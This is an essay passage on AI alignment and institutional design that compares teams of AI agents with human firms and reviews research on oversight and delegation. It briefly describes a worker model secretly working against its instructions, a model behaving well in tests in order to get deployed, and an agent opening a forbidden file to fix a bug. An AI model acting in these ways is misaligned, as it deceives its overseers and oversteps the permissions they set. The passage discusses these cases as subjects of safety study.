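Defenders of this idea distinguish reasoning about the future from trying to bring about a particular future. A ghostwriter can write a politician's thirty-year plan for the railways without caring whether anyone carries it out. The ghostwriter has to think hard about trains and budgets thirty years ahead, but only to produce the text that the politician would have written. A model could reason about long-range problems in the same way and still have myopic aims.

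Critics reply that somebody must do the long-range reasoning for the plan to work, and that this reasoning is the source of the danger. In their view, the developer moves it into the group, then copies it back into the model by having the model imitate the group. An accurate imitation includes any deception the group would practice, while a rough one may lose the ability that made the group worth imitating.

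The defenders accept that a model which imitates a deceptive group will be deceptive, and conclude that developers should train it to imitate a group they can trust. Myopia would serve only to prevent new deception from arising during the copying. The defenders also accept that training a model to imitate people isn't enough, because the model could have some other aim and still give matching answers. The two sides disagree mainly about whether developers can reliably train a capable model that has no aim beyond its current answer.

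The critics seem right that long-term planning has moved from the individual model to the group. That doesn't defeat the argument, because a plan for a dam ought to look ahead, and what matters is whether anyone with bad aims is doing the planning. But the argument then depends heavily on the group, and its defenders have put most of their effort into the model.

Experience with firms suggests two reasons to doubt the group even if Anna is completely honest. All 111,111 members share her blind spots, so their checks can all miss a mistake that she would never notice. Her question must also pass down through five levels, and if each handover preserves 95% of what she meant, about 77% of her meaning reaches the bottom.

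### Where firms are no better than their best employee

The existence proof uses firms to show what narrowly tasked members can do together, but Yudkowsky questions whether firms also show how much AI systems could do. In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, he argues that firms are far better than individuals only at work that many people can do in parallel. No single Boeing engineer could design an airliner as good as the company's. But in 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have played Go little better than its strongest player. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against a worldwide crowd that voted on its moves.

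Hiring more people helps little at Go because the skill of a group's best player rises slowly as the group grows. If skill follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 people will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100,000 about 4.4. Making the group 1,000 times larger therefore improves its best player by less than two standard deviations.

Yudkowsky thinks company strategy, like Go and unlike aircraft design, doesn't divide well into separate tasks. He thinks firms often have worse strategies than their smartest employee would choose. Firms are no faster than the people in them, and those people have to communicate in words. An advanced AI could think faster, improve its own methods and use more computing power within a single mind. If so, the record of firms understates what AI could do on problems that don't divide well.

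In 2016 a company, DeepMind, did beat one of the world's best Go players, using a program called AlphaGo. It had turned the game into an engineering project that many people could work on in parallel. Firms can therefore build tools to get around some of the limits Yudkowsky describes, although in this case the tool was an AI system.

Current AI teams share some of the limits of firms. When the agents that built a C compiler all ran into the same bug, they progressed no faster than one agent, and most AI teams still communicate in text. AI teams can also do worse than firms on work that needs varied members. The human record therefore probably understates what AI organizations can do where speed or one long chain of thought matters, and overstates it where differences between members help.

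### Are firms already misaligned?

Some people argue that the world already contains powerful agents with bad goals, because a large company is more powerful than any person and may harm the public for profit, as tobacco companies did. Some of them conclude that firms are the real danger, and others that AI will be no worse than firms, which people have survived so far.

*Corporations vs. superintelligences* rejects both conclusions. A company's staff are people, and even tobacco executives would refuse an order to destroy humanity. An executive who might go to prison for a crime has a reason not to commit it, even if the company would profit. Companies also face rivals, governments and trading partners whose staff are as intelligent as their own and think at the same speed. Most companies have limits on what they will do to survive, and some barely respond to competition.

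This is a good reply to the claim that AI will be no worse than firms, because an organization of AI models could lack every restraint on firms that it lists. The models might not refuse, they can't go to prison, and they could act faster than outsiders could respond. Firms therefore show how much harm an organization can do while these restraints are partly working.

The reply works less well against people who worry about firms themselves. Tobacco companies did enormous harm without the unity of purpose that Yudkowsky finds missing in firms. General Motors also did harm, though its engineers didn't want anyone to die. Firms are poor examples of a single-minded agent, but they show that an organization can keep doing harm that few of its members would choose.

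### Management methods for machines

A developer can borrow a management method from firms without deciding whether firms are a reassuring precedent. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (2026) proposes a rule similar to the test for analogies. If AI agents have the problem the method solves in firms, the developer builds a version that software can enforce. If they don't, the developer drops the method. If the evidence is incomplete, the developer treats the method as a hypothesis to test.

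Rauba and colleagues borrow the economics of principals and agents. Economists distinguish *moral hazard*, in which the principal can't see what the agent does, from *adverse selection*, in which the principal can't tell what kind of agent it is dealing with. A worker model that secretly works against its instructions is a case of moral hazard, like an employee who shirks. A model that behaves well in tests so that people will deploy it is a case of adverse selection, like a seller who hides a used car's faults. The secrecy has a different source in machines, which includes internal computations that neither people nor other models can reliably read.

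Their main example of a remedy is a bonus for a gold miner whose employer can't see how hard the miner works. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one third to two thirds, and otherwise the find is worth $500. With a $100 bonus for the larger find, hard work brings the miner an extra $33 on average, which is enough to make up for the effort. The miner therefore works hard, and the employer's expected profit rises from $1,000 to about $1,433.

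The $33 may not influence a worker model's behavior. Rauba and colleagues reply that economists' assumptions fit AI models better than they fit people, since developers train models to optimize an objective. But a model trained with rewards doesn't necessarily seek rewards afterwards, as Drexler argued in 2019. Rauba and colleagues don't test any of their remedies on a team of models.

A later paper, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), measures agency loss by whether a system followed its instructions as well as whether it finished the task. If an agent fixed a bug by opening a forbidden file, that would count as a loss even though the fix worked. The measure also distinguishes losses caused by the principal's limited view from those caused by poor coordination, so a developer could use it without assuming that any worker had bad aims.

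Xian and colleagues borrow more widely, from research on how organizations divide work, grow and avoid accidents. Some organizations do dangerous work for years with very few disasters. Researchers have found that these organizations look for small failures, distrust simple explanations, stay aware of what is happening on the front line, prepare to recover from errors, and let experts overrule their superiors in a crisis.

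Xian and colleagues base a change in coding agents' rewards on the first habit. A complete program that runs earns the largest reward, and individual steps earn little or none. An agent has to run its code before it commits a change, which is meant to discourage unwarranted shortcuts. They compare debates between models to conflict in an office, where some disagreement improves decisions but too much makes them worse.

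These are worked examples supported by other people's studies rather than a new experiment. Xian and colleagues would judge a principle by whether it improves average performance over some alternative. That is an odd standard for methods taken from organizations whose main concern is rare disasters. A change that improved an agent's work on 99 tasks but caused a catastrophe on the hundredth could still raise the average, unless the measure weighted the catastrophe heavily enough.

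Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), all at Google DeepMind, give the broadest treatment in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They borrow Barnard's zone of indifference, among other ideas, and worry that models have a very wide one. When a task passes along a chain of agents, each may carry out a slightly wrong request without questioning it. They want agents to stop and ask when a request is permissible but ambiguous. They also borrow the *authority gradient* from aviation, where junior crew members sometimes fail to challenge a much more senior captain. They too suspect that training makes models reluctant to object.

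Their most distinctive proposal is *contract-first decomposition*. An agent may delegate a task only if somebody can check the result precisely. Otherwise, it has to divide the task until each part has a suitable check, such as a software test. This suits the C compiler well, but some tasks can't be divided into parts that can be checked this way. Dividing up a business strategy, for example, doesn't let anyone test whether it is wise. The rule also wouldn't have caught the two clerks in the imaginary bank, because each clerk's work would pass its own check, so somebody would still have to test what the parts do together.

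Other parts of the framework rely less on how an agent thinks. An agent that delegates a task can pass on only the permissions the task requires, which limits the damage a faulty worker can do, whatever its motives. Reputation depends partly on motives. Tomašev and colleagues expect it to give agents a reason to behave well, because a bad record would reduce their future earnings. This incentive may influence the company that runs an agent more than the agent itself. But customers can use the record to avoid unreliable agents even if no agent cares about it.

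Tomašev and colleagues suggest that most current AI agents have no hidden agenda, a less alarming starting point than Rauba and colleagues'. They support their framework with earlier research but report no experiment showing that agents that followed it would do better.

Such experiments should be easier to run on AI organizations than on firms. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) suggests giving the same population of AI researchers two sets of publishing rules, one from human science and one designed for machines. The paper also warns against simply copying human institutions.

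*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) describes a study along these lines, with 2,304 runs covering every combination of six sets of rules and four levels of pressure to break them, an average of 96 runs per combination. A run ended as soon as the planner successfully handed the job to a capable specialist, so the study can test whether rules affect a planner's choice of specialist, but not how they affect an organization over a long project.
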